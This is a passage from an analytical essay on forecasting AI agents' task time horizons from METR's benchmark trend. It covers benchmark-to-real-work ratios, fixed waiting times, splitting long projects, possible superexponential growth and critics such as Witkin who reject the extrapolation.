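| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 12 | 13 months | 25 months |
| 33 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 133 | 25 months | 49 months |

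Even a large constant ratio delays a forecast by only a year or two, because exponential growth quickly makes up the difference. The delay is shorter when progress is faster. With Naam's ratio of 33 and METR's latest doubling time, the delay would be a year and a half, about the gap between Kokotajlo's and Halstead's August medians.

### A growing ratio slows the trend

If the ratio itself doubles every *r* months while the benchmark horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon on real work doubles every:

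1 / (1/d − 1/r) months

At OpenAI, the estimated ratio at 50% success grew about 1.5-fold from March to October, a rate that doubles it every 12 months. With *d* at 3.6 months, the horizon on delegated work doubles every 5.1 months. The next table starts from horizons of 27 hours on the benchmark and 2.2 hours on delegated work, both in November 2026.

| Months until the 50% horizon reaches | One working month | One working year |
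|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | 9 | 22 |
| Delegated work, constant ratio | 22 | 35 |
| Delegated work, growing ratio | 32 | 51 |

A constant ratio delays either target by 13 months. A growing ratio delays the first by about 23 months and the second by about 28, with longer delays for later targets. If the ratio doubled as fast as the benchmark horizon, the real-world horizon would stop growing.

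The forecast date depends heavily on the success threshold. Extrapolating the 1.3-fold growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon puts a one-month horizon 14 years away, which mainly shows how fragile this method is.

### Fixed waiting time sets a ceiling

Suppose a project takes 12 months, with 8 months of work and 4 months of waiting for outsiders. Under Kwa's rule, with speed proportional to horizon raised to the power 0.39, a tenfold longer horizon makes the work about 2.5 times as fast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year.

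| Years from now | Work | Waiting | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 3.3 months | 4 months | 7.3 months |
| 2 | 1.3 months | 4 months | 5.3 months |
| 3 | 0.5 months | 4 months | 4.5 months |

Projects like this finish twice as fast after about 18 months and 2.5 times as fast after 31 months. They take four and a half years to reach a 2.9-fold speed-up and never reach a threefold one. This model therefore gives no date for a fourfold speed-up, however long the horizon grows, unless the organisation shortens the wait.

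### Observations that would tell the cases apart

If the ratio between the benchmark horizon and the horizon on real work stays constant, real work trails the benchmark by a fixed number of months, but if the ratio grows, the lag lengthens. Waiting time that doesn't shrink can stop finish dates from improving even while the horizon on delegated work grows at full speed, so its effect appears in project records and not in success rates.

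OpenAI's figures allow a crude check. Its horizon on delegated work was 51 minutes in March 2026, a level METR's best model had reached about 12 months earlier. By October it was 2.2 hours, about the level GPT-5 had reached 14 months earlier, in August 2025, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On METR's later suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a two-hour horizon, so the lag could be as long as 18 months. The lag therefore seems to have grown by two to six months over a seven-month period. This suggests a growing ratio, but two data points are too few to settle it, and researchers may have started delegating harder work.

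To separate the cases properly, a company would need both project delivery dates and success rates on a fixed sample of past requests. If projects include waiting that nobody can shorten, lead times would not fall below the length of that wait, even as the success rate rose.

### Whether month-long tasks are a different kind of task

All these calculations treat a month of work as a longer version of a day of work. Kwa doubts this assumption because every task in METR's suite is self-contained, while most human projects lasting months involve other people.

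The 2025 paper lists further differences, which Transformer quotes. The tasks have no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and the environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it. Few penalise a single mistake or require the agent to economise on a scarce resource. In a month-long project, by contrast, a customer may change the specification in the second week, and a developer has to notice which finished parts are now wrong.

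Cotra argues that task length may matter less beyond a certain point. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a team can divide a month's work on an online shop into parts such as the checkout and the stock list. Most long software projects may consist of tasks that each take a few weeks at most. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

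METR's November figure implies an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 5 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that horizon would reach 80 hours in the first half of 2028. About 17 months later, it would reach the full working year that Kokotajlo requires.

Splitting a project also creates a reliability problem. If a 160-hour project is split into 20 pieces of 8 hours each, METR's formula, with a 27-hour horizon and the steeper slope, gives an agent a 74% chance of completing each piece. If the pieces were independent and nobody repaired the failures, all 20 would succeed about once in 400 attempts. An 80% chance of finishing the project would require a success rate of about 99% on each piece. Splitting therefore depends on agents catching and repairing one another's mistakes, an ability that a time horizon doesn't measure.

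Cotra thinks the extreme version probably won't fully work, because people on a team rely on a shared understanding that a list of tickets can't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, and could document far more than human teams do. She cites agents that wrote a C compiler and a web browser, which would take a person weeks or months. Both projects had unusually precise specifications, so they support her argument for well-specified projects but are weak evidence about projects whose goals change.

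Her colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that a team finishes in a week would then count as a one-week task, even if it took a year of labour. That would suit forecasts about whole organisations, but the measure would include time spent on meetings and handovers that agents might not need.

### Whether horizons could grow faster than exponentially

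Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AI as capable as people at everything would have an unlimited time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. Cotra's point about splitting projects supports the same conclusion, since the step from one-year to two-year tasks might require few new skills.

Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the remaining doublings would then take 3.6/0.1 = 36 months in total, and the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and compares this scenario with steady growth and with doublings that take 10% longer each time.

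| Months until the horizon reaches | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 8.7 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| One working year | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| Infinity | 36 | Never | Never |

The three paths differ by less than two months at the first target, far less than the uncertainty in any measured horizon. There is therefore hardly any data to test the assumption, even though it can move a forecast by two decades.

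Early results fell short of the superexponential forecast in AI 2027. In a LessWrong thread begun by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter pointed out that the forecast put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. Opus 4.5, the leading model that winter, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, which at METR's usual ratios implies an 80% horizon of at most an hour.

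The doubling time for time horizons has shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave 210 days for the long-run trend, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025. METR's estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days. The shortening could be the start of superexponential growth or a single change to a faster exponential.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to rapid growth in reinforcement learning. It expected that growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of computing budgets. Even with that slowdown, two years at the faster rate would leave horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend. METR found no such slowdown by November 2026. Doubling times well below 3.6 months in 2027 would make the superexponential case much stronger, while a return to seven months would favour the essay's explanation.

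### Critics who reject the extrapolation

Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, argues that METR's graph "cannot be saved" and that people should stop using it. He objects that METR recruited its human testers largely through its staff's contacts, timed only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slowness despite the bonuses for speed. He also estimates that nearly two thirds of the HCAST tasks he could trace carry some risk that models saw them or their solutions in training.

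METR argued in its 2025 paper that absolute errors matter little, because even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, agents would still do software tasks lasting days or weeks within a decade. By the delay formula, a tenfold error makes the forecast date 23 months later at a seven-month doubling time, so the argument holds if the error is the same factor at every task length.

Witkin replies that it isn't. Experts may do very short tasks in much the same time as anyone else but finish long ones far faster. Suppose METR's times are twice too long for one-hour tasks and six times too long for 27-hour tasks. Then the time horizon would have grown from half an hour to 4.5 hours since March 2025, rather than from 1 hour to 27, and the doubling time would be 6.3 months instead of 4.2. In this example, the growing ratio appears within the benchmark itself. The stable doubling times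 in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis don't rule this out, because ErnestScribbler couldn't check who did the hardest tasks.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that the time a task takes is a poor measure of its difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three fifths as hard. The essay also argues that a benchmark needs problems whose solutions someone can specify in advance. These tend to be easier and are the ones companies can train on, so the essay considers them a poor basis for predicting world-changing abilities.

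Commenters replied that a trend can predict well without a theory behind it, and that METR found similar growth on its messier and cleaner tasks. The essay also described most of the benchmark's tasks as very simple, and METR has since added much longer ones. But the 27-hour figure still comes from tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues also found weak results on judgement, which fits the essay's claim that AI does best where success is easy to specify.

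Even a sound trend may measure something a user doesn't value. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares an engineer who checks an agent's work every few hours with one who wants to delegate the longest possible task. By METR's formula, if the horizon grew from 27 hours to 270 and then 2,700, success on a four-hour task would rise from 84% to 97% and then 99.6%. Each increase would let the second engineer delegate tasks ten times longer, but the first would soon have almost nothing left to gain. A forecast date for economic impact therefore depends on how many people work like each of them, which METR's graph doesn't measure.
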